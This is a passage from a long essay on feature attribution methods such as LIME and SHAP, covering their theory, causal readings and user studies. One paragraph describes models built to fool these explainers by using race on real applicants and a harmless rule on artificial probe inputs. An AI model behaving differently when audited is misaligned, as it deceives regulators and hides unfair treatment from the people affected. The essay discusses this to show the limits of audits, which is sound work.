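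However, direct queries require the user to already have a question. Someone who suspects nothing about patient IDs won't think to change the ID, but a list of highlighted components might bring it to her attention. So it makes sense to use attributions to find things to test with direct queries.

### Where LIME stands

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem does not apply to LIME. They class LIME, along with gradient methods, as a local approximation because its weights don't have to sum to any particular value. The version they study uses random noise instead of the usual masks, much like C-LIME.

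This version can also fail. Its weights are average slopes, so the noise has to match the region the user is asking about. Suppose a model's output rises with income between $45,000 and $55,000 but falls steeply above that. If the noise typically shifts income by $20,000, the average slope will probably be negative, and the applicant will wrongly conclude that a small raise would hurt her. Much less noise would give the correct sign.

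LIME with masks can't show how a small change to a patch would affect the prediction, because it only removes patches. Two image networks that agree on every masked version of a photograph will get the same weights, even if slightly brightening the dog's ear makes one network more confident and the other less. LIME has this limit even though its weights need not add up to the whole prediction.

The theorem limits the conclusions that people can draw from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes overstate it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

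### Results from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knows from the prediction. They start with the models the user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the final set of models is less able to fit random labels than the set that matched the prediction alone.

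By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for records that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of other records without changing that average or those outputs. SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth, but the proof uses only the sum of the SHAP values. A user who knows the prediction and all the SHAP values can work out the model's average output, which rules out some trees. The developer could provide the same information by publishing the average.

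Günther and colleagues also show that anchors with precision below 1 are uninformative about deep trees, and that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. They treat LIME as an approximate gradient and don't analyse its masks. Their conclusion that current explanations of complex models are meaningless without further assurances seems too strong, because the class of all decision trees contains much more erratic functions than training on real data is likely to produce. But a user who relies on a trained model being less erratic needs some evidence of this. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers provide it, either by vouching for the model's smoothness or by stating how far from the input the explanation remains valid.

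SHAP values can also be zero for a feature that the model uses, so they are not a safe way to decide which features it ignores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model with two features whose data all lie on a ring. The model depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect. Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values solves this problem, because the values then cover the unrealistic combinations too. If a feature's values are still zero everywhere, the model ignores it. The researchers proved a similar guarantee for Kernel SHAP, which holds even if Kernel SHAP estimates the true Shapley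 values badly.

When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed may change which one it mainly relies on. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature without ties, not that shares add up. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models makes the ranking stable but reports interchangeable features as tied. This helps a researcher studying the data, but a rejected applicant needs to know about the one model that scored her.

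Some critics want to repair Shapley values and others want to replace them. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the formula but changes the definition of *v*(*S*), which avoids the known cases where SHAP gives unsatisfactory results. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the usual SHAP scores provably lack rigour, and they recommend methods based on formal logic for high-stakes decisions. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many of the criticisms but rejects "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. This is a reasonable defence of using SHAP to get ideas about a model, but it is less convincing when a user wants to act on a particular conclusion that she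 could check by running the model.

Comparing several attribution methods is no substitute for such a check. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and two simpler methods with the effects of directly changing a network's internal features. How closely the methods agreed with each other did not predict how closely they matched the measured effects. The attributions were well above chance at locating sentiment inserted into a text, but they failed to locate deletions.

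## Three causal questions and which of them a highlight can answer

A doctor who sees "sneeze" highlighted in green next to a flu prediction may have three questions. Would the model's output change if the record did not mention sneezing? What did the model do with that entry when computing its output? And does sneezing cause flu? Flu causes sneezing, not the other way around, but the entry "sneeze" may still cause the model to output a high probability of flu.

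Ribeiro and colleagues promise only a qualitative understanding, but a reader could take their phrase "led to the prediction" to mean that the prediction would have been different without the symptoms, or that the model used the symptoms to reach it. LIME doesn't look inside the model and collects no data on patients, so it gives direct evidence only about how the model's output changes when the input changes. Researchers disagree about whether even that evidence is causal.

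### Masking as an experiment

The case for reading a highlight causally starts with the random masks. If someone compared the model's outputs for real restaurant reviews with and without the word "food", the two groups would differ in many other words too, and any of these could explain a difference in output. For photographs, LIME avoids this problem by flipping a coin to decide whether to hide each patch, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatment at random. The pictures with and without a given patch then have the same mix of other patches on average, so only that patch or chance can explain a difference in output.

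*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) represents tests of this kind with a causal diagram in which the original input and the choice of features to perturb together determine the altered input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, also treat a program's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the values entered into the program. The two normally match, but an experimenter can delete "sneeze" from a patient's record without changing whether the patient sneezes.

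When independent coin flips decide which components to keep and all masks count equally, a component's weight estimates the average effect of adding it, across all combinations of the other components. For "food" in the three-word example, that average is 0.75.

This is the effect of one treatment under particular conditions. Replacing a patch with grey is a different treatment from replacing it with its mean colour, just as a different dose would be in a drug trial. The sampling and the kernel determine how much each combination of the other components counts, and the default kernel lowers the weight for "food" from 0.75 to 0.46. For text, LIME does not remove words independently, so the weight doesn't measure the effect of one word alone. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas can give a slightly non-zero weight to a word that has no effect on the model's output, although it shrinks towards zero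 as the text gets longer.

In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) argue that LIME and SHAP cannot support any causal interpretation, because these methods run the model on inputs unlike real data and because a surrogate never matches the model exactly.

The objection about the surrogate seems too strong, because a surrogate that fits badly can still give the correct average effect. In the three-word example, the surrogate predicts 1.25 for a text where the model outputs 1, but its weight for "food", 0.75, is exactly the average effect of adding that word. For patches, too, the weight converges to the average effect however badly the surrogate fits, as long as all masks count equally. A bad fit means that a patch's effect depends on which other patches are present, so the average may describe few individual pictures well.

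The objection about unrealistic inputs is more serious. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) responds to it by defining masking as an intervention that keeps some features and replaces the others with independent draws from background data. Under this definition, the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs is part of what the method is meant to measure, not an error. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to know what masking does, but users usually care about inputs the model will receive in practice.

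The difference matters most when someone has built the model to deceive. Palacio and colleagues cite work showing that such models can fool both LIME and SHAP. Suppose a lender's model relies on race for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule whenever a record looks artificial. LIME would correctly estimate how its alterations affect the model's output, but a regulator would learn nothing about how the model treats real people. So unrealistic inputs can make the estimated effect irrelevant, but it is still a causal effect. Palacio and colleagues read LIME's weights as the local "influence" of features, which seems to mean some kind of effect.

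### When deleting a word changes nothing

An average effect can differ greatly from the effect in a particular case. The three-word model outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The word "food" has the top weight, but deleting it from a text with all three words leaves the output at 1, because the other two words are enough. Deleting only "about" or only "everything" also leaves the output at 1, because "food" is enough.

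Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened *but for* some act. No word in this text passes that test, because removing any single word would leave the outcome unchanged. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause, as when two people each fire a fatal shot at the same victim.

| Word | Weight, all masks counting equally | Output after deleting only this word | Output with only this word left | Combinations of the other words in which it matters |
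|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| about | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| everything | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

A component is necessary for an output if removing it would change the output. It is sufficient if keeping it guarantees the output whatever happens to the other components. "Food" is sufficient but not necessary here, while "about" is neither. "About" is still relevant, because it becomes necessary once "food" is removed and "everything" remains.

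In a shorter text that contains "about" and "everything" but not "food", deleting either word changes the output from 1 to 0, so both are but-for causes. With equal counting, each gets a weight of 0.5. Yet deleting a word with a weight of 0.75 makes no difference in another text, so a larger weight does not always mean that deleting the word would have a larger effect.

Single deletions are not necessarily the better test. Most people would call "food" a cause of the output in the longer text, just as they would blame both people who fired. A method that deletes one word at a time would give all three words a score of zero, as if the model had ignored the whole text. LIME removes several words at once, so it detects that "food" matters in most combinations, but the weight alone doesn't show whether the combination in the actual text is one of them.

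*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* describes the standard test, which compares the output after perturbing a set of features with the output after perturbing none. Applied to one word at a time, this test would miss all three words. The paper proposes scoring features by necessity and sufficiency instead. Two methods from earlier sections come close to testing these properties separately. The deletion sets of Martens and Provost would be "food" with "about", or "food" with "everything", since the output falls to 0 only if one of these pairs is removed. An anchor tests sufficiency and would list "food" alone.

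The same can happen with the flu model. If deleting "sneeze" doesn't change the prediction, "headache" may have been enough by itself. Deleting both would show whether the prediction depended on having at least one of the two symptoms.

### The same weights from different machinery

LIME uses only the model's outputs for the altered inputs, so two models with the same outputs for these inputs get the same weights, apart from sampling noise. Such models can still work very differently inside. For the rule in the three-word example, one program might look for "food" first, output 1 if it finds the word, and check the other two words only if it doesn't. Another might give two points for "food" and one point each for "about" and "everything", and output 1 if the total is at least two. A third might look up the answer in a table with eight rows.

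All three programs give the same output for every possible text made from these words, so "about" gets a weight of 0.25 in each. But on the full text, the first program never checks for "about", while the second adds the word's point to the total. So the second program used the word for this prediction and the first did not, and no number of altered inputs could reveal this difference.

Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the requirements that attribution methods may satisfy. It is sensible if an explanation is supposed to describe how outputs depend on inputs, since the programmer's choice of implementation then shouldn't matter. But it also guarantees that the explanation can't help a user who wants to know how the model works internally.

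A weight supports a limited conclusion about what happens inside the network. If removing a patch changes the output while everything else stays fixed, some part of the network must respond to that patch. But the change doesn't show which part responds, or whether the network detects a dog's ear or just a sharp edge.

Finding that out requires access to the model's internals. Palacio and colleagues argue that methods with such access provide much more direct evidence of how a model reaches its decision. Their example is MDNet, a network for diagnosing bladder cancer that writes a diagnosis and shows which areas of the image it attended to for each word. But they don't interpret MDNet's maps causally either, because other researchers dispute what attention scores mean. To test what an internal value does, one has to change it and see whether the output changes, not just observe it. A black-box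 method can't do this.

### From the model to the world

A model can depend on a feature that has no effect on the outcome it predicts. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. A model trained on monthly figures may predict more drownings when ice cream sales are high. Entering a higher sales figure raises the prediction, so the figure has a causal effect on the model's output. But banning ice cream would not prevent drownings, because hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming. Statisticians call the weather a confounder, a common cause that makes two things rise and fall together.

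A proxy stands in for a cause that the data don't include. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from a record that mentions yellow fingers but not smoking. The model will probably rely on yellow fingers, and masking that entry will lower the predicted risk, although removing the stains from the patient's fingers won't lower their actual risk.

Cheng and colleagues ask when an effect on the model does reveal a cause in the world. They study what they call the model intervention effect, the change in the predicted probability when one yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and all others keep their values:

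MIE = *P*(*y* | *X*ᵢ = 1, others unchanged) − *P*(*y* | *X*ᵢ = 0, others unchanged)

They average this over a dataset and prove that the average is non-zero for exactly the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

- the data show all the dependencies that the real causal structure implies, and no others;
- the model has learned the probabilities in the data precisely;
- nobody has left out a relevant variable;
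- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

The flu model fails the last condition because sneezing and headache are effects of flu. Even perfect weights would not show what causes the disease. This is not a flaw in the model, since doctors also diagnose from symptoms. The ice cream model fails the condition on relevant variables because its data leave out temperature and the number of swimmers. If the data included them, a precise model would not need ice cream sales.

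Real datasets nearly always leave something out. Cheng and colleagues show that if every missing direct cause has a recorded cause or effect, the average will be non-zero for the true direct causes and for these stand-ins, but it may also be non-zero for other features. In the lung cancer example, some people have yellow fingers because they work with dye. A good model would use the entry "works with dye" to discount the yellow fingers, so the entry affects the prediction even though dye is unrelated to the cancer in this example. An analyst can catch the mistake by checking whether dye workers get lung cancer more often than other people. Some misleading features pass this check, though Cheng and colleagues found them to be rare in their experiments. If a missing cause has no stand-in, they advise against any causal interpretation.

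The theorem is also not useful for identifying indirect causes. If a gene causes lung cancer only by making people smoke more, and the data include smoking, the gene's average effect on a precise model is zero, though a public health researcher might still care a great deal about the gene.

For images, Cheng and colleagues suggest a different target, the process by which people label pictures. The pixels come before the label, so no feature can be an effect of the label. If a classifier has learned this process accurately, the features that affect its output are the ones that lead people to choose the label. A classifier that responds mostly to the background has probably not learned it. This is a reasonable way to read highlights on a photograph of a husky, but the highlights are then evidence about how people label the photograph rather than about huskies.

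### How often researchers make the jump

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They read the papers themselves, had a language model review them too, and resolved the disagreements. Of these papers, 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about relationships in the underlying data. For example, some used SHAP values to say which smartphone features customers prefer or what drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

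The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Reviewers at the leading journals may catch the mistake more often, or researchers who publish there may be more careful. The sample is better evidence about SHAP than about LIME, because 94% of the papers used SHAP and only 13% used LIME (7% used both). Some claims about the data are not causal, but phrases such as "drives satisfaction" are hard to read as anything else.

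Wang and colleagues then tested how often such conclusions would be right. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 records each, varying the number of features, the strength of their correlations, and the complexity of their effects. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate of several kinds of model and explained it with SHAP and LIME. Because they had written the rule that produced the outcomes, they could check the explanations against it in two ways.

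The direction score is the share of cases in which the explanation correctly indicates whether the true outcome rises or falls when a feature changes. A score of 0.5 is about as good as guessing. The strength score is a rank correlation between how the explanation orders features by importance and how the true rule orders them. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Both methods scored high on average, and SHAP scored higher than LIME on direction. But for some datasets LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, and so did SHAP's strength score. A researcher with one real dataset can't tell from the explanation whether hers is one of these.

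More accurate models had better explanations. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Correlated features were the main problem, because a model can use one in place of another and predict equally well.

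The simulations were probably easier than real research, because the model's features included every cause of the outcome and none of its effects. The strength score also compares each method's results on the trained model with its results on the true rule. If LIME gets a feature's importance wrong in the same way both times, the score doesn't reflect the error.

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models. When the explanations agreed, the strength score was usually higher (the correlation was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME). For direction, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.22, so agreement is a poor guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome. Averaging LIME over several runs helped a little but did not remove the bad cases. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and testing them by other means,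 which seems right given how large the worst errors were.

### Methods that name their causal target

Palacio and colleagues think a causal interpretation is more likely to withstand scrutiny if the explanation method rests on causal theory. Several researchers have built such methods, which differ in what they estimate and how much the user has to assume.

| Method | What it estimates | What the user must assume |
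|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | Each input's share in the output when an experimenter sets inputs directly | That the inputs determine the output |
| Causal Shapley values | Each feature's share in the prediction, including its effect through other features | A rough causal order of the features, and the reason why features at the same level are correlated |
| Explanatory causal effect | The change in the prediction when one feature switches and all others stay fixed | No hidden common causes, and data that reflect the causal structure |
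| Causal Attribution Score | Each action's share in the effect of several actions on the real outcome | No unmeasured confounding, well-defined actions, and enough comparable people with and without them |

**Interventional Shapley values** come from a dispute about missing features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the SHAP software is right to ignore correlations between features, although Lundberg and Lee's definition takes them into account. If an experimenter sets one input by hand, the other inputs don't change, so the program should draw them from the data without regard to the value that was set:

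*E*[*Y* | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)] = *E*[*f*(*x*ₛ, other inputs drawn from the data)]

The "do" means that we set *X*ₛ to this value instead of just observing that it has it. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. The definition with correlations gives each feature a share of 1/4, although the model ignores the second. The interventional definition gives 1/2 to the first feature and 0 to the second.

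An interventional explanation requires no knowledge of the world because it describes only the model. Heskes and colleagues find it too narrow for that reason. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. An interventional explanation attributes none of the prediction to the season, even though the season largely determines the temperature.

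**Causal Shapley values** let the other features respond as they would in reality. If the program sets the season to winter, it draws the temperature from winter days. Each feature's share has a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. Heskes and colleagues applied this to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October with 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Ordinary SHAP values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed them partly to the season and explained the two days differently, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

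The user has to supply the causal order, and the data may not be able to confirm it. Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea alone, and people with apnoea are often obese. Obesity receives part of the attribution if it and apnoea influence each other, but none if a gene causes both, because changing someone's weight would then not affect the apnoea. Both causal assumptions can fit the same data equally well. Even with the right assumption, the attributions describe effects on the predicted hours of sleep, which may differ from effects on the actual hours.

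Janzing and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues answer different questions, so neither has refuted the other. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending program reads the field "sex" needs the interventional version. A woman who suspects that her sex affected her score through her job history would want the causal version, which requires a defensible account of how sex affects job histories.

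**The explanatory causal effect** of Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, is close to a single deletion. It is the difference

*P*(*y* | do(*X*ᵢ = 1), do(others = *x*′)) − *P*(*y* | do(*X*ᵢ = 0), do(others = *x*′))

where *y* is the model's prediction and *x*′ holds the other features at chosen values. Li and colleagues estimate it from a table of records and the model's predictions for them, without running the model on artificial inputs. A search procedure first finds the features that directly affect the prediction, and the method then compares records that match on all the others.

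This avoids the objection about unrealistic inputs, but it requires assumptions about hidden causes and enough matching records. Someone with access to the model could avoid those assumptions by changing the input and running the model again. Overdetermination also remains a problem, since the effect of "food" is zero when "about" and "everything" are held in place. Li and colleagues partly address such cases by also scoring combinations of features.

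Their results were often similar to LIME's. For one person in a census dataset, both methods ranked being unmarried as the strongest reason for predicting a low income, with scores of 0.31 and 0.28. For a newsgroup post that a classifier had labelled as Christian, both ranked "rutgers", the name of a university, highest. The classifier plausibly relied on that word, even though it has nothing to do with Christianity. Li and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with and judged the differences by what seemed reasonable to them, so the experiments don't show which method is more accurate.

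**The Causal Attribution Score** is the only one of these methods that aims at the real outcome. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, start with a set of actions that someone could take and the effect of taking them all together:

*E*[*Y*(all actions) − *Y*(no actions) | *X* = *x*]

Here *Y* is what actually happens to a person with characteristics *x*, regardless of what any model predicts. The method uses the Shapley formula to divide this effect among the actions. An action's score is the absolute value of its share divided by the sum of the absolute values of all shares. The scores omit the sign of each share, so Georgiades and Varnava advise keeping the original shares when choosing an action.

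On simulated data with three actions and known effects, the score's average error was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a method that measured one action at a time. The advantage grew when the actions strongly affected each other's results and disappeared when their effects simply added up. Accuracy in picking out the most important action improved less, from 77.5% to 80.3%.

On real data, Georgiades and Varnava used a variant that explains why a treatment helps some people more than others. One dataset covers 9,915 people, some of them eligible for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan. The other covers 5,099 participants in a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. In the Pennsylvania data, having exactly one dependant ranked 13th among the features SHAP used to explain predicted unemployment, but second among those that explained differences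 in the bonus's effect. In the 401(k) data, having an individual retirement account ranked second for the predicted outcome but seventh for differences in the effect.

The two methods explain different things, so one would expect their rankings to differ. The difference doesn't show that the new ranking is right, or that acquiring a dependant would make the bonus work better. The estimated effects were also uncertain. For a typical participant in Pennsylvania, the estimated effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120. Dividing such an estimate into precise shares can make it look more certain than it is.

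The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is easier to defend for the Pennsylvania data than for the 401(k) data, because the Pennsylvania data come from an experiment. People who are eligible for a 401(k) may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record, such as how much they care about saving when they choose an employer. If so, the Causal Attribution Score would divide up an estimated effect that is partly due to those differences, and the shares would still add up to that estimate.

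## What people learn from highlighted components

Even an accurate highlight does harm if it leads people to a wrong conclusion, as happened when the business researchers read SHAP values as facts about customers. We can learn which conclusions people draw only by running experiments with them. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three in 2016, with very encouraging results. Later studies with stricter controls have mostly found smaller benefits, and in some of them people who saw explanations were more willing to accept a wrong prediction.

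### Choosing which predictions to show

A hospital that wants to judge a whole model can't read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a few of them with a procedure they call submodular pick. The user sets a budget *B*, the number of explanations she is willing to read. LIME then explains every prediction in a dataset, and the program stores the absolute weights in a table *W* with one row per document and one column per word. Each word *j* gets an overall importance,

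*I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ)

which is high if the word matters in many documents. The coverage of a set of documents *V* is

*c*(*V*) = Σ *I*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the words that appear in at least one explanation in *V*. The program starts with an empty set and keeps adding the document that increases coverage most, until it has *B* documents.

Suppose LIME explains four posts with two words each, all with a weight of 1. The words are "Posting" and "Host" for posts 1 and 2, "Posting" and "Re" for post 3, and "church" and "faith" for post 4. "Posting" has an importance of √3, or 1.73, "Host" has 1.41, and the other words have 1 each. The program first picks post 1, whose words have a total importance of 3.15. Post 2 would then add nothing, post 3 would add 1 and post 4 would add 2, so it picks post 4. A user who reads only these two explanations sees every word except "Re".

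This greedy method may miss the best set, but its coverage is always at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the maximum. Coverage ignores the sign of a weight, so if "not" counts for the prediction in one review and against it in another, the program treats the word as covered once it has chosen either review. The procedure also doesn't work for photographs yet, because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

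### Newsgroup posts, wolves and huskies

The first experiment used the classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism that relied on words such as "Posting". Its accuracy on the test posts was 94.0%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand, scored 88.6%. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages about each subject and ran both classifiers on them. The original scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier.

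Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six posts with six words highlighted in each, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Either LIME or a greedy procedure that removes one word at a time chose the highlights, and the posts were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in all four, but they did better with LIME than with the greedy procedure, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts.

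In the second experiment, other crowd workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten highlighted words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers trained a new classifier for each person without those words. Five new people did the same for each of the ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that these pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The three rounds removed about 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. With submodular pick, at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of the removed words.

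For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to predict "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights and answered the same questions.

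| | Before highlights | After highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

### What the 2016 designs leave open

The husky experiment had no control group that looked at the ten pictures a second time without highlights, so we don't know how many students would have thought of snow anyway. Twelve had already named it, and being asked the same question twice suggests that the first answer missed something. The researchers also didn't include a good classifier. If highlights had lowered trust in that one too, the fall from 10 to 3 in the number of students who trusted the bad classifier would look much less impressive.

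The flaw was also unusually easy to find. The misleading feature can be described in one word and fills much of the picture, and all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, where they would have learned about misleading correlations. A network that relies on the texture of a small area of fur would be a harder test.

The newsgroup experiments also had no comparison group that worked without highlights. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people missed the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts, so the text alone would probably not have been enough. But the workers' success depended on already knowing, as anyone would, that the word "Posting" is not evidence of atheism.

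Simulated users provide even weaker evidence, because the researchers chose which features they would distrust. In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues labeled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it, and the simulated user had to identify such predictions from their explanations. LIME did best for all four classifiers, on both book and DVD reviews.

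However, the simulated user applied a cruder rule to two of the three methods compared with LIME. With LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and checked whether its prediction changed. With the greedy procedure or a random list, the user rejected the prediction if any untrustworthy word appeared. A random list of ten words contains at least one about 94% of the time, so that user rejected nearly every prediction. The researchers used the cruder rule because these lists have no weights, which is true, but the result then mostly shows that weights are useful to someone who already knows which words are untrustworthy.

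Another simulation was closer to the newsgroup task. The researchers added ten artificial words that were linked to the label in the training data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were nearly equal but whose test accuracies differed by at least five percentage points. Over 800 runs, the simulated user picked the better forest most reliably with LIME and submodular pick. The simulated user recognised every artificial word, which a real user might not.

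### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict the model's output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. In one version, the students studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they predicted what the model would do when an input changed slightly, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The model was wrong on half the inputs, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

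LIME raised students' accuracy on income records by 11.3 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71% (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point (interval about −9 to 11). Anchors, the short sufficient rules, raised accuracy by 5.0 points on income records and 1.7 points on film reviews, but neither gain was statistically significant. These students could not answer "I don't know", whereas participants in the 2018 test of anchors could.

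One film review shows how LIME can fail to help people predict a model's output on an altered text. The review called the film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04 and an intercept of 0.91, which suggests that no single word mattered much. When three of the five words were changed, the model's prediction switched to negative. After seeing an explanation, students predicted the model's output on the altered review correctly in only 7 of 13 answers.

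Even the positive result for tables is somewhat uncertain. Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on two kinds of data, and with ten comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as LIME's about 13% of the time. The students always saw the examples without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from practice. Practice can't account for all of it, because none of the other four methods gained more than 5.3 points on the same records.

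In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) further support the result for tables. They assigned 335 crowd workers to see signed weights from LIME or SHAP, positive weights only, or no weights at all, and asked them to predict a model's output for five-column records about wines, forests or people's incomes. People who could see signed weights predicted significantly better than those who had never seen any weights. Participants added up the bars showing the weights, which nearly gives the model's output. But people who had trained with weights also did better when the weights were hidden, so they had learned something about the model. The exact pattern varied between datasets.

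Hiding the negative weights made people's reasoning less reliable. In a preliminary study with 20 students, one student who saw only positive weights assigned a wine to the first class whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than "Alcohol", without looking at either value. In the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of reasoning to the crowd workers' answers and estimated that 22% to 35% of those who saw only positive weights ignored the weights. This is a reason to reconsider the common practice of showing only the patches that support a prediction. The participants were a select group, since another 165 people had failed a simple comprehension check.

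*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tried to replace the participants with software agents trained on the task from Hase and Bansal, and found the same ranking of methods. After 16 examples, the agents scored 94% with LIME, 89% with anchors and 82% without explanations. But each agent saw the explanation of the input it had to predict, which the students in the corresponding test did not. The agents' scores are evidence of how much information the weights contain, but they are little help in judging how much of it a person would use.

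### Where to look and what to look for

The husky experiment had no control group, and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) best addresses that gap. The researchers recruited 1,150 crowd workers, of whom 723 passed their checks, and assigned each person to one group of about 30. Participants saw 15 pictures with the model's predictions, in three batches. After each batch, they predicted the model's output for seven new pictures without highlights. One group never saw highlights. Another saw a heatmap unrelated to the model, in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

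The pictures showed huskies and wolves, leaves from two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart, or two species of fox that the model often confused. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests. The six methods did not include LIME, but they did include occlusion, a fairly similar method that covers one part of a picture at a time and records how the output changes.

| Highlights during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
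|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated heatmap | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

For huskies and wolves, all three methods in the table were significantly better than no highlights. This makes it much more likely that the 2016 students learned about the snow from the highlights and not just from a second look. For leaves, the improvements were smaller, and of these three methods only SmoothGrad's was significant. For foxes, none of the six methods helped.

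Colin and colleagues think the highlights failed for foxes because they show users where to look without showing what to look for. If the model relies on snow, highlighting the snow is enough. If it distinguishes two foxes by the shape of their ears, a highlighted ear doesn't show the user whether a pointed or a rounded one counts as evidence. This fits the finding that highlights helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. With only three sets of pictures, the explanation is plausible but not established, though it also fits the fact that patches, as components, can't express shape or colour.

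Scores on a standard test of faithfulness to the model, which removes the highlighted pixels, did not predict how much a method helped people. Some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. The methods also differed in how their heatmaps looked, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only where the highlight was.

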